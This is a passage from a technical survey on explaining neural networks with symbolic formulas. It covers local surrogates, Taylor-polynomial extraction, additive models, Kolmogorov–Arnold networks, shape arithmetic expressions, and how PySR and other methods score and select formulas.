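Dhar and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, but here the smoothed networks lose more than 0.2. Ordinary linear regression scores roughly 0.6 on both datasets, about as well as these networks. The directly fitted formulas do worse than that even though their class contains every linear formula, so the fault lies with the search, which ran for only ten generations. (In the main experiment λ could be as low as 0.001, and the networks may have lost much less.)

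Smoothing a network with a penalty produces a different function, so a formula that fits the smoothed network well may fit the original no better than before. Whether this matters depends on which model people will use. If a hospital can retrain its network with the penalty and deploy the smooth version, the formula explains the deployed model, though that model is somewhat less accurate than the original. If the original stays in use, the formula should be scored against the original. If the formula itself is used, the network was only a training aid and doesn't need to be explained.

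### Formulas for one neighbourhood at a time

Another way to make a small class sufficient is to ask it to fit only the region around a single input, as LIME does with a linear model. Fong and Motani extended this idea in 2025 with SLIME, which replaces the linear model with a formula from symbolic regression. It also uses real data in the fit. As *SymTorch* implements it, the method takes the input of interest x*, finds its J nearest neighbours in the data, and draws synthetic points from a bell curve around x*. It then looks for the formula s that minimises

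Σ exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) · [f(z) − s(z)]² over the synthetic points + M · Σ [f(z) − s(z)]² over the neighbours.

The exponential gives less weight to distant synthetic points, and M sets how much weight the real neighbours get. A larger J widens the region the formula has to cover, because the spread of the synthetic points depends on the spread of the neighbours.

*SymTorch* compares SLIME with LIME on six classification and two regression datasets, at five random inputs per dataset. On average, SLIME matched the networks much more closely than LIME did, but the results varied from point to point. On the Adult dataset, which has 108 inputs after encoding, SLIME's probabilities at x* were closer to the network's at four of the five points, but at the fifth LIME matched almost exactly and SLIME did not. At another point, SLIME was nearly right at x* but chose the same class as the network in only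 32 percent of the surrounding region, no better than LIME.

The formulas can also be hard to read. One of those for Adult gives the probability of a class as

1/(x₂₄ + (x₃₃ + x₂₅)(x₃₈ + 32.90(x₄₈ + x₄₇ − 1.03(x₂₄ + x₄₉)(x₁₁ + x₆₁))) + 1.06).

Few people could say how raising x₂₄ changes the formula's result, and nothing keeps that result between 0 and 1. The reader also needs a new formula for every input. A linear model with nine weights would be much easier to follow.

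The benchmark probably does not measure the benefit of a richer class. LIME ran with its default settings, which draw sample points from across the training distribution, while SLIME was fitted to points from the same kind of neighbourhood that the test used. At one point in a breast-cancer dataset, LIME's linear model agreed with the network on essentially none of the surrounding region. With two classes, reversing that model would have produced almost perfect agreement, and the reversed model is also linear. The linear class therefore contained a good approximation that LIME's procedure failed to find. Fitting a linear model to SLIME's sample points would separate the effect of the function class from the effect of the sampling.

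In a small enough region, a linear class should usually be sufficient. The benchmark's networks use max(0, x) units, so around almost every input there is a region where the network is exactly linear, apart from the last step that turns scores into probabilities. But LIME can't simply use a very small region. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's linear model may degenerate as the neighbourhood becomes very narrow, probably because LIME samples widely and then gives distant points little weight, leaving almost nothing to fit.

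Two other proposals use function classes between linear models and free-form formulas. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* fits a function made of straight pieces. *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, by Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, uses adaptive regression splines built from hinges such as max(0, x − 3). Both classes suit networks made of max(0, x) units, because a few hinges can reproduce a corner that a smooth formula would round off.

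### Reading a polynomial off the weights

All the methods so far query the model and search for a formula. A polynomial, however, can be calculated directly from the network's weights. Pablo Morala and colleagues do this in *NN2Poly* (2023) by replacing each unit's activation function with its Taylor polynomial, substituting layer by layer, and collecting terms.

A network with two tanh units shows how this works. Suppose it computes

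f(x) = tanh((x₁ + x₂)/2) − tanh((x₁ − x₂)/2).

Near zero, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

f(x) ≈ x₂ − x₁²x₂/4 − x₂³/12.

The reader can see from the polynomial that x₂ raises the output near zero and that x₁ weakens this effect whether x₁ is positive or negative, which is hard to see from the weights. The calculation uses no random search, so running it twice gives the same polynomial. Collecting terms makes it easy to compare two networks.

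The approximation is only good while the input to each unit stays small.

| x₁ = x₂ | Network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 |

Adding more Taylor terms doesn't help at x₁ = x₂ = 2, because the series for tanh(u) converges only for u between −π/2 and π/2. Morala and colleagues therefore constrain the weights during training to keep each unit's input in that range. As with Dhar and colleagues' penalties, the network being explained was trained to be easy to explain. The method may fail on a network that is already in use. It also needs smooth activations, which rules out max(0, x).

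A second problem is that the polynomial grows quickly with depth. Cubic approximations in two successive layers produce a polynomial of degree 9, which with ten inputs has up to 92,378 coefficients. Truncating it at degree 3 leaves 286 but loses some fidelity. A narrow function class with a direct construction avoids the search, but the resulting expression can still be long.

### Away from the sampled inputs

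A fidelity score applies only to the kind of inputs it was measured on. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, and the two inputs are always nearly equal in the data. The formula 2x₁ then has almost perfect fidelity, but it wrongly implies that changing x₂ alone does nothing. A random test split can't reveal the error because it has the same correlation, but querying the network at inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ widely would. Querying a network takes little compute, yet Dhar and colleagues fit their formulas only at the training inputs.

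Dan Friedman and colleagues studied this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as matching nested brackets. They simplified the networks' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their number of dimensions, then checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals. The two agreed consistently better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones, such as unfamiliar nesting structures. When they disagreed on new inputs, sometimes the network was correct and sometimes the simplified version was. The study did not test formulas, but they could have the same problem.

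*SymTorch* (2026) reports a test of formulas on the Lorenz equations, three simple equations with chaotic solutions. The experimenters mixed the three variables into ten measurements and trained a network on a single trajectory. They replaced the network's central part with formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the symbolic version. Both errors are small compared with the variance of 8,631, so both versions have an R² above 0.998. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the symbolic version had a much lower error than the network.

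This is a success for prediction. Polynomials suited the Lorenz equations, whose terms multiply at most two variables, and the formulas probably couldn't reproduce whatever peculiarities the network had learned from its one trajectory. The result is less encouraging as an explanation of the network. The formulas and the network had very different errors on the same inputs, so they must have disagreed there. Anyone who used the formulas to predict the network's behavior on a new trajectory would have expected it to do much better than it did.

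Test inputs should reflect how people will use the explanation. Data on typical customers is enough if users only want to know how the network treats typical customers. If they want to know what it would do after a change in the market, they need to query it on the inputs they expect after that change and report fidelity on those inputs separately. A narrow function class can help or hurt fidelity there, depending on whether its functions happen to extrapolate the way the network does.

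### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use explanations of this kind for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is one of them. She also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary, because on tables of meaningful inputs a readable model can usually be about as accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

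The results above give her some support. A linear regression would predict wine quality better than the network that Symbolic Pursuit explained. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, a linear model fitted directly to the costs beat the linear surrogate of his network. Where SMPF's formulas predict as well as the Yacht models they approximate, it would be simplest to use the formulas instead.

Abroshan and colleagues offer two replies. A user may need to know why a particular model works and have no interest in replacing it. The training data may also be unavailable, for instance for privacy reasons, even though the model can still be queried any number of times. Both are good replies for an auditor examining a model that somebody else built and deployed, because Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. But neither reply answers her first argument. The auditor's formula will still be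 wrong somewhere, so the auditor should report both the average error and where the largest errors occur.

A different reply is that a network can make a good formula easier to find. *SymTorch* gives an example in which networks must fit ten data points and satisfy a known physical equation. These networks can then generate thousands more points for the formula search. This is a reason to use networks to find laws, but it does not settle whether one should explain a black box that makes decisions about people.

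For ordinary tabular data, experiments can settle part of the dispute. One can fit the same function class to the network's outputs and to the labels, with equal search effort, and compare both formulas with the labels. If the formula fitted directly to the labels does as well as the other, the network added nothing for prediction. Dhar and colleagues report direct fits for two datasets, but their search was so weak that linear regression beat it, so their comparison can't settle the question.

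## Models built from one-variable curves

An explanation can show the functions in its formula as graphs instead of naming them. The function class then consists of freely fitted curves of one variable, combined by addition or a few other operations, and the explanation is a short formula with a plot of each curve. This is useful because a search that must name every function can pick the wrong name, and some curves have no short name.

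### Additive models

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the best-known class of this kind, the generalised additive model (GAM), in 1986:

link(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The functions f are called shape functions. The link converts the output to a scale on which effects add up, such as log-odds when y is a probability. Early GAMs used splines. Later versions use stepped curves built from decision trees, or small neural networks (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026). One can fit a GAM to labels or to the outputs of a black box, in which case it is a surrogate for the black box.

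Suppose the curve for age is 0.2 at age 50 and 1.2 at age 70. Changing a patient's age from 50 to 70 then raises the predicted log-odds by 1, whatever the patient's other measurements. A reader can learn this from a single graph, which is the main attraction of this function class.

The height of a curve at one point means little by itself. Adding 5 to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the blood-pressure curve leaves every prediction unchanged, so software fixes the heights by a convention, usually that each curve averages zero. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) treats a curve's value as that input's contribution to the output, which is true only relative to such a convention. With a logistic link, a reader also needs all the other curves to know how much a change in one curve changes the probability. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a risk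 of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a risk of 1 percent only to 2.7 percent.

Correlated inputs cause a worse problem. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, then f₁ + h and f₂ − h fit about as well as f₁ and f₂ for any smooth curve h. Two fits could therefore make almost the same predictions, even though one shows x₁ raising the output and the other shows x₁ lowering it.

A curve describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses a model of pneumonia risk that gave patients with asthma a lower risk, apparently because hospitals had treated them more intensively. The model was accurate on test data but would have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated patient with asthma. The mistake was easy to notice because the model was readable.

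### Adding pairs of inputs

A GAM can't represent interactions, such as a drug that helps only older patients. In 2013, Yin Lou and colleagues added a function for each chosen pair of inputs and called the result GA²M:

link(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Thirteen inputs have 78 possible pairs, too many to show. Lou and colleagues fit the single-input curves first, then repeatedly add the pair that most reduces the remaining error, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes.

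A plot of a pairwise term is a heat map, with colour showing the term's value at each combination of two inputs. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, Rich Caruana and colleagues argue that pairwise terms remain intelligible because people can look at these maps. *BAM* (2026) disagrees because each map can have a complicated shape. It restricts every pairwise function to an ellipse whose parameters describe the map. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2024) adds that a reader can no longer study the plots separately, because one input may appear in several of them.

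Their objection is sound, and a simple product illustrates it. The function x₁x₂ equals

½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

A GA²M can show the function x₁x₂ either as two flat curves and a heat map of the product, or as two rising lines and a saddle-shaped map. Someone who looked only at the curve for x₁ would conclude from the first version that x₁ has no effect, and from the second that it has a steady positive effect.

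Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also measured how much accuracy these models lose on noise-free physics formulas compared with XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees. The table gives three of their nine results, as R² against the formula's output.

| Formula | GAM | GA²M | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²) | 0.229 | 0.966 | 0.989 |
| Torque, rF·sin θ | 0.760 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
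| Radiated power, q²a²/(6πεc³) | 0.444 | 0.835 | 0.988 |

Adding pairwise terms closes most of the gap for all three formulas, though less of it for radiated power, which multiplies and divides four inputs. A high score on a product can also be misleading. The best approximation to x₁x₂x₃ by the pairwise form of symbolic metamodeling had an R² of 0.973, and no GA²M can do better, whatever the shape of its pairwise functions.

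### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Instead of adding more inputs to each function, one can feed sums of curves into further curves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, built a neural network this way, using the layout of Kolmogorov's theorem but not its irregular functions. An ordinary network multiplies each signal by a weight on the connection and applies a fixed function at the node. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learnable curve on every connection, and its nodes only add. Node j of a layer computes

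yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

Each curve φ is the sum of a fixed smooth function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a cubic spline, both with adjustable scale. Gradient descent adjusts the splines. A KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves.

Kolmogorov's formula has two layers of curves, but a KAN can have more, which can make the curves smoother. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with the function exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))). A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN learned strongly oscillating ones and fitted worse. Liu and colleagues also proved that when a smooth representation exists, doubling the number of spline intervals can cut the maximum error about sixteenfold. The theorem doesn't establish which functions have such a representation.

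"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" gets a formula by starting with a network that is too large and shrinking it. Its worked example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), starts from a [2, 5, 1] network.

1. They train the network with a penalty that discourages it from using many curves. The size |φ| of a curve is the average of its absolute values over the training inputs, and |Φ| is the total for a layer. The penalty for each layer is

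   λ · ( |Φ| − Σ (|φ|/|Φ|)·log(|φ|/|Φ|) ).

The sum, including its minus sign, is an entropy. It is zero if one curve accounts for the whole total and log 2, or about 0.69, if two curves share it equally, so it favours having a few large curves. With λ = 0, all five middle nodes stayed active. With λ = 0.001, two did, and they were near mirror images of each other. With λ = 0.1, only one was left. The researchers then keep only the middle nodes whose largest incoming and largest outgoing curves both have a size above 0.01, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves. Next, they replace each curve with c·f(ax + b) + d, where f comes from a library of named functions, using a grid search to find a and b and linear regression to find c and d. The user can pick f by eye or ask the program for suggestions. Here the three functions are a sine, a square and an exponential. Finally, they train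 the constants a, b, c and d of all the curves together. If the error falls to the limit of machine precision, they take the formula to be correct.

The program then printed exp(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

The procedure explains only the KAN itself. To explain an existing network of another kind, someone would have to train a KAN on that network's outputs. The formula could then differ from the original network because the KAN imitates it imperfectly, because the named functions only approximate the KAN's curves, or both.

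### Two names for one curve

Step 3 is the weak point, because several functions in the library can fit the same curve. Suppose an edge has learned sin(x), and its training inputs lie between −1 and 1. A hyperbolic tangent with a = 0.77, b = 0, c = 1.306 and d = 0 differs from sin(x) by at most 0.0035 on that interval, with an R² above 0.99999.

| x | sin(x) | 1.306·tanh(0.77x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
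| 1 | 0.841 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 1.191 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 1.281 |
| 4 | −0.757 | 1.300 |

Outside the interval, the sine turns back while the hyperbolic tangent levels off. A reader would take the sine to mean that the effect repeats and the hyperbolic tangent to mean that it saturates. The learned spline is an approximation, and an error of a few thousandths could change which function fits better. The R² of the fit doesn't indicate this problem, and querying the curve further out doesn't help, because the network had no training data there.

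### The original examples

Liu and colleagues tried the method on several formulas of known structure. For xy, pruning reduced a [2, 5, 1] network to [2, 2, 1], with curves that were straight lines and parabolas. The pruned network computed the product using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). For x/y with positive inputs, the pruned network was [2, 1, 1] and used exp(log x − log y). For √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), pruning reduced a [4, 3, 3, 1] network to [4, 2, 1, 1], which matches the formula's structure exactly.

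All three decompositions are correct, but the first makes a simple product hard to recognize by writing it in terms of squares, as Symbolic Pursuit's formula for x₁x₂ did. *KAN 2.0*, an August 2024 follow-up by Liu and colleagues, added nodes that multiply.

Another example is the relativistic formula for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN for it by hand, but pruning found a network with only two layers. They explain this with the identity

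(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v).

This account is plausible, although the identity needs only one middle node and the pruned network had two. The pruned network's root-mean-square test error was about 0.0012, compared with 0.0006 for the best ordinary network. Across their physics formulas, Liu and colleagues found the two kinds of network about equally accurate. They also note that pruned KANs were usually smaller than the ones they had designed. This may make the pruned networks harder to interpret, because each curve does more than a person would expect.

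The number of curves grows quickly on harder targets. For one type of Bessel function, with its order and argument as the two inputs, the smallest KAN with an error below 0.01 had the shape [2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1], which is 29 curves in five layers. On images of handwritten digits, a [784, 100, 10] KAN had 79,400 curves, too many for anyone to read. It took about fifty times as long to train as an ordinary network of the same shape and was about as accurate.

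Extra depth can also make a network harder to read when the target doesn't need it. Liu and colleagues fitted exp(sin(πx) + y²) with more than the two layers it requires. When they used a straight line as the fixed part of each curve, the extra curves came close to the identity function, so a reader can skip them. With their default function, the network could become complicated despite the penalty. They describe this as a suspected pathology and don't resolve it.

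### Whether the formulas are correct and stable

In the preprint's abstract, Liu and colleagues claim that KANs outperform ordinary networks in accuracy and interpretability. In the 2025 conference abstract, they limit the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". They also acknowledge there that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic regression benchmark. They blame the network's flexibility, which lets it fit functions that have no formula, and propose restricting the function class. They also argue that benchmarks miss two advantages: users can watch the curves form during training, and a KAN can learn a function that isn't in the library. In their example, exp(J₀(20x) + y²), the network learned the Bessel function J₀ numerically, whereas an ordinary search without J₀ among its primitives would never find the formula. Both advantages come from looking at the curves, so they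 don't answer the criticism that the formulas are often wrong.

*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the naming step on ten physics formulas with a library of 25 functions. It compared the standard procedure, which names each curve separately, with one that names curves in context. The in-context procedure starts with the most important unnamed curve and tries each function in its place, training the whole network for 100 steps each time. It keeps the function that gives the lowest overall error, then moves to the next curve.

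The standard procedure was unstable. On a formula for kinetic energy, its mean squared test error over three random seeds averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, a spread so large that one run must have produced nearly all the error. Naming in context gave 0.74 ± 0.39. On the friction law F = μN, the standard procedure had a median error of 9.49 across different network widths, penalties and pruning schedules, compared with 0.02 for the best contextual version. If μ and N are spread evenly from 1 to 5, as in the usual version of this benchmark, an error of 9.49 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.63. The networks had multiplication nodes, so the function class contained the correct formula.

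In-context naming had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the standard procedure did best when the curves were sums of bell-shaped bumps instead of splines, though on one of these the differences could be due to chance. So the way a network stores its curves affects which names they get, which is a concern if the names are meant to explain the network.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Naming in context uses much more computation, and Sovrano and colleagues did not give both methods the same amount. They also switched off an option in the standard procedure that favours simpler functions, reasoning that several functions often fit a curve almost equally well, so an arbitrary simplicity score would decide between them. That is fair, but the option might have made the baseline more stable.

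They score formulas by test error and describe the formulas' consistency only qualitatively, so the study doesn't show how often two seeds return the same formula. The errors suggest that exact recovery was uncommon. Even the best procedure's median error ranged from about 0.00003 to 0.64, far above the machine precision that Liu and colleagues use as their sign of success. However, each training stage lasted only 200 steps, so some correct formulas may have had imprecise constants. Naming in context also can't distinguish the sine from the tangent above if the rest of the network works equally well with either on the training range.

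### Arithmetic on plotted curves

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's shape arithmetic expressions (SHAREs) combine variables and fitted curves with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, as in s₁(x₄·s₂(x₂)) + x₁/s₃(x₃). The reader gets the formula and, instead of a named function for each s, a plot of it. GAMs are a special case, and so are closed-form expressions if the curves are restricted to functions such as exp and sin.

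Without restrictions, such expressions could be as unreadable as any others. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar therefore allow only what they call transparent SHAREs, which follow two rules:

- Applying a curve to a single variable, or to a transparent expression, gives a transparent expression.
- Combining two transparent expressions by arithmetic gives a transparent expression only if they have no variable in common.

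They also forbid constants and forbid applying one curve directly to another, since a single curve could do the work of both.

The second rule lets a reader study the two parts separately. If one part ranges from 1 to 2 and the other from 3 to 4, and they share no variable, their product ranges from 3 to 8. This reasoning fails if the parts share a variable. For example, if x runs from 0 to 1, treating the two halves of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, but the difference is always 0.

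Each variable therefore appears at most once, so a formula with n inputs has at most 4n − 2 nodes, compared with 3n − 1 for a GAM. For ten inputs, that is 38 nodes versus 29.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar report that 86 of 100 equations in a standard physics collection can be written in a form that satisfies the rule. For example, the relativistic Doppler formula, ω = ω₀·(1 + v/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), contains v twice, but it can be written as ω₀·s(v/c), where s is a curve that rises without limit as v approaches c. The heart-disease formula from the beginning, x₁x₂(1 − x₂·exp(−x₁)), can't be rewritten this way. In a transparent expression of two inputs, the slope in x₁ divided by the slope in x₂ is always a function of x₁ times a function of x₂, and for this formula it isn't. Physics equations are also a favourable sample, so trained networks may fit this form less often.

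### When a formula is longer than its curve

A stress–strain curve records how much force per area a metal bears as it stretches. Engineers read it in segments: a straight elastic part up to the yield strength, and then plastic deformation until the metal breaks. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar ran PySR on a measured curve for aluminium at 300 °C. A formula of size 5 had an R² of 0.53 and one of size 10 had 0.77. It took size 18, by their count, to reach 0.97:

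y = 168·cos((7.23 − cos(exp(−421x)))·(x − 2.03)) − 88.1.

Nobody could find the yield strength in this formula, but an engineer can point to it on the plot.

The comparison depends on counting the plot as one symbol. Their program stores each curve as a small neural network with about 470 weights, so expression size understates the length of the description, as it did with the many digits of Boué's constant α. The plot is easier to read because people are good at reading graphs, not because it contains less information.

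Their best example concerns heating ice. The inputs are the mass m in grams, the starting temperature t₀ between −100 and 0 °C, and the energy E in calories, and the output is the final temperature. A GAM had an R² of 0.758 and jagged curves, a GA²M had 0.875, and PySR reached 0.867 at size 40. The SHARE

t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀))

had 0.999. The curve s₂ was nearly a straight line with slope 0.49, because each degree below zero costs about half a calorie per gram. The curve s₁ rises to 0 °C, stays flat while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays flat while the water boils, and rises again. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar read physical constants off it. The rising parts gave specific heats of 0.53 for ice and 1.01 for water (the true values are 0.50 and 1.00), and the flat parts gave 78.9 calories per gram for melting and 540.9 for boiling (true values 79.7 and 540).

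This is a very good result, but PySR's failure owes something to its primitives. The printed formulas contain cosines, logarithms and exponentials, which are poor at making corners. With max and min among the primitives, and u = E/m + t₀/2, the relation is roughly

t = 2·min(0, u) + max(0, u − 80) − max(0, u − 180) + 2.08·max(0, u − 720).

That is a closed form of moderate length, with every threshold visible. Whether a search would find it is another matter.

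Fitting SHAREs is slow because the program uses genetic programming to choose the structure and has to train each candidate's curves before scoring it. With 500 candidates in each of ten generations, that can mean 5,000 rounds of training. Training can also fail to find the best curves. On an artificial medical dataset whose true form was a sum of three curves, a model of that form had an R² of 0.999. Wrapping a fourth curve around the sum lowered R² to 0.989, although the fourth curve could have been a straight line that changed nothing.

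### Plots against named functions

Few formats make values easier to read than a plot of a single curve. Without a calculator, a person can find the output at any input, see where it peaks and notice a threshold. Reading gets harder when curves feed into other curves, because the reader has to carry a number from one plot to the next and small errors can grow. If the last curve is an exponential, misreading the sum that enters it by 0.05 changes the answer by about 5 percent.

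A plot gives no value outside the range of the data, which is often appropriate. A named function can extrapolate, which is useful if there are independent reasons for choosing that function. However, the extrapolated values may be badly wrong, as with the sine and the tangent. The software behind a plot may also return values outside the range, but they are unreliable. In a KAN, for example, the spline drops to zero shortly beyond its last grid point, so the curve follows whatever remains of the fixed function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which was included to help training.

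Named functions are clearly better for algebra. A reader can prove from tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v) that adding two speeds below that of light never gives one above it. A plot of the last curve would show only that it flattens somewhere near 1. A reader can also differentiate a formula exactly, solve it for an input, or check whether it equals a formula from another run. Comparing plots between runs takes more care, because curves in a sum can shift up and down and curves in a product can exchange constant factors. For example, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar fitted the torque formula rF·sin θ with three curves and got −(0.98r + 0.07)(F + 0.02)·s₃(θ), where the minus sign means s₃ is an upside-down sine.

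That example also suggests a way to combine formulas and plots. Two of the three curves were visibly straight, so Kacprzyk and van der Schaar replaced them with lines and kept the third as a plot. More generally, one can replace each curve that obviously matches a function in the library, refit the remaining constants after each replacement, as MorphingNet does, and leave the other curves as plots. For each replacement, it would help to report the second-best match and how well it fitted, so that readers can see when, for example, a tangent fits as well as a sine.

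## How formulas are scored and compared

A formula search usually returns several candidates, ranging from short and crude to long and accurate. Picking one requires a measure of simplicity and a rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. Changing either can lead to a different formula, even with the same function class and network.

### PySR's selection rule

PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each size. The Pareto front consists of the recorded formulas that are more accurate than every smaller one. The table shows an invented example, with mean squared error as the loss.

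| Nodes | Formula (invented) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.00 | none |
| 3 | 2.3x₁ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.3x₁ + x₂ | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.2x₁·exp(x₂) | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 1.2x₁·exp(x₂) + 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 1.2x₁·exp(x₂) + 0.1·sin(x₁) | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The score measures how much each added node reduces the loss, on a logarithmic scale:

score = ln(loss in the row above / loss) / (nodes − nodes in the row above).

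PySR's *API Reference* lists three selection rules, and each picks a different formula here. "Accuracy" picks the formula with the lowest loss, which has eleven nodes. "Score" picks 2.3x₁, which has the highest score, although its loss is more than three times the lowest. The default, "best", discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest (here, above 0.375), then picks the one with the highest score among the rest, which is 1.2x₁·exp(x₂). *SymTorch* describes choosing by score alone, which would give 2.3x₁.

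The cutoff depends on the most accurate formula found so far. If a longer run adds a formula with 20 nodes and a loss of 0.15, the cutoff falls to 0.225 and only the new formula passes it, so PySR selects that one instead of 1.2x₁·exp(x₂). This is more of a problem for surrogates than for formulas fitted to measurements. Noise limits how well any formula can predict new measurements, but a network's outputs contain no noise, so longer formulas can keep improving. Anyone explaining a network should therefore look at the whole front, not only the selected row.

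Other rules are just as sensitive. Gao and colleagues take the shortest formula whose error is within about 10 percent of the lowest. In the table above, this rule selects the formula with eleven nodes if error means the loss, but 1.2x₁·exp(x₂) if error means the square root of the loss. The selection changes because a 10 percent margin on the square root is a 21 percent margin on the loss.

PySR also has to control size during the search, since long formulas would otherwise crowd out short ones. The traditional method adds a fixed penalty per node to the loss. Cranmer instead multiplies the loss by a factor that is larger when formulas of the same size have recently been more common, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas. The current documentation lists a default of zero for the fixed penalty and 30 for the size limit. It also lists 31 populations of 27 trees, far fewer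 than in Cranmer's 2023 paper.

### Alternatives to counting nodes

Counting nodes treats a sine and a plus sign as equally hard to read. The simplest correction is to give each operation its own weight, as *SymTorch* does. PySR lets users set weights for operations, constants and individual inputs, so a familiar measurement can have a lower weight than an obscure one.

A limit on nesting rejects certain combinations of operations outright. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of banning trigonometric functions inside other trigonometric functions. PySR can also limit the size of an operation's arguments. Its *Features and Options* page recommends allowing only a single constant or variable as an exponent, which permits (x + 3)^5.5 but not 5.5^(x + 3).

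Description length is the number of bits needed to write a formula down. Silviu-Marian Udrescu, Max Tegmark and colleagues used it in the second version of their program AI Feynman, released in 2020. A formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k·log₂n bits, and each fitted constant adds more, depending on its size and precision. At a precision of 0.01, the constant 2.31 adds about log₂231, or 7.9 bits. Boué's formula has only twelve nodes, but its description length would be large because it includes every digit of α.

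Exhaustive symbolic regression, by Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira, tries every formula up to a size limit. It ranks each formula by the total number of bits needed to record the formula and its errors, so it needs no separate rule such as PySR's factor of 1.5. However, the number of bits needed to record an error depends on how much noise the user expects. A network has no measurement noise, so the user has to choose a tolerance, and a tighter tolerance favours longer formulas.

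Ekaterina Vladislavleva, Guido Smits and Dick den Hertog proposed the order of nonlinearity in 2009. It measures how sharply a formula can curve by estimating the degree of polynomial needed to approximate it. In outline, a constant has order 0 and an input has order 1. The order of a sum is the larger of its two parts' orders, and the order of a product is the two orders added together. For a function such as exp, the order is the lowest degree of polynomial that matches the function within a chosen tolerance over the range of its argument, multiplied by the argument's order.

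The next table gives scores for three formulas for x between 0 and 2. The weighted count counts a sine or an exponential as three units. The precision of constants and the tolerance for the order of nonlinearity are both 0.01.

| Measure | sin(exp(x)) | 2.31x + 0.47 | x·x·x + x·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted nodes | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Description length, bits | 4.8 | 23.4 | 14.3 |
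| Order of nonlinearity | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| Ban on exp inside sin | rejected | allowed | allowed |

The four numerical measures rank the formulas in four different orders. By node count, sin(exp(x)) is the simplest, but by order of nonlinearity it is by far the most complex. The exponential needs a polynomial of degree 4, and the sine, whose argument runs from 1 to 7.4, needs degree 6. Multiplying the two degrees gives 24, which is too high, since a single polynomial of degree 12 can match the whole formula. The straight line has the longest description because of its two fitted constants, although most people would probably find it the easiest to read.

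The order of nonlinearity also depends on the data. If x runs only from 0 to 0.1, sin(exp(x)) is almost a straight line and its order falls to 1. This lower order is reasonable if the reader only needs to know how the output behaves in that range, but the formula is no easier to work with.

Node count depends on the list of primitives, and the eml operator is an extreme example. The square of x has three nodes when written as x·x, but two if squaring is a primitive. If cubing is a primitive too, x·x·x + x·x shrinks from nine nodes to five, the same as the straight line. Node count also depends on which constants are available. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* gives an example in which the primitives are addition, subtraction, multiplication, two inputs and the constants 1 and −1, so the number 3 has to be built as 1 + 1 + 1, which takes five nodes. Even with fixed primitives, the same function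 can have several sizes. For example, x·x·(x + 1) always equals x·x·x + x·x but has seven nodes instead of nine.

### SRBench

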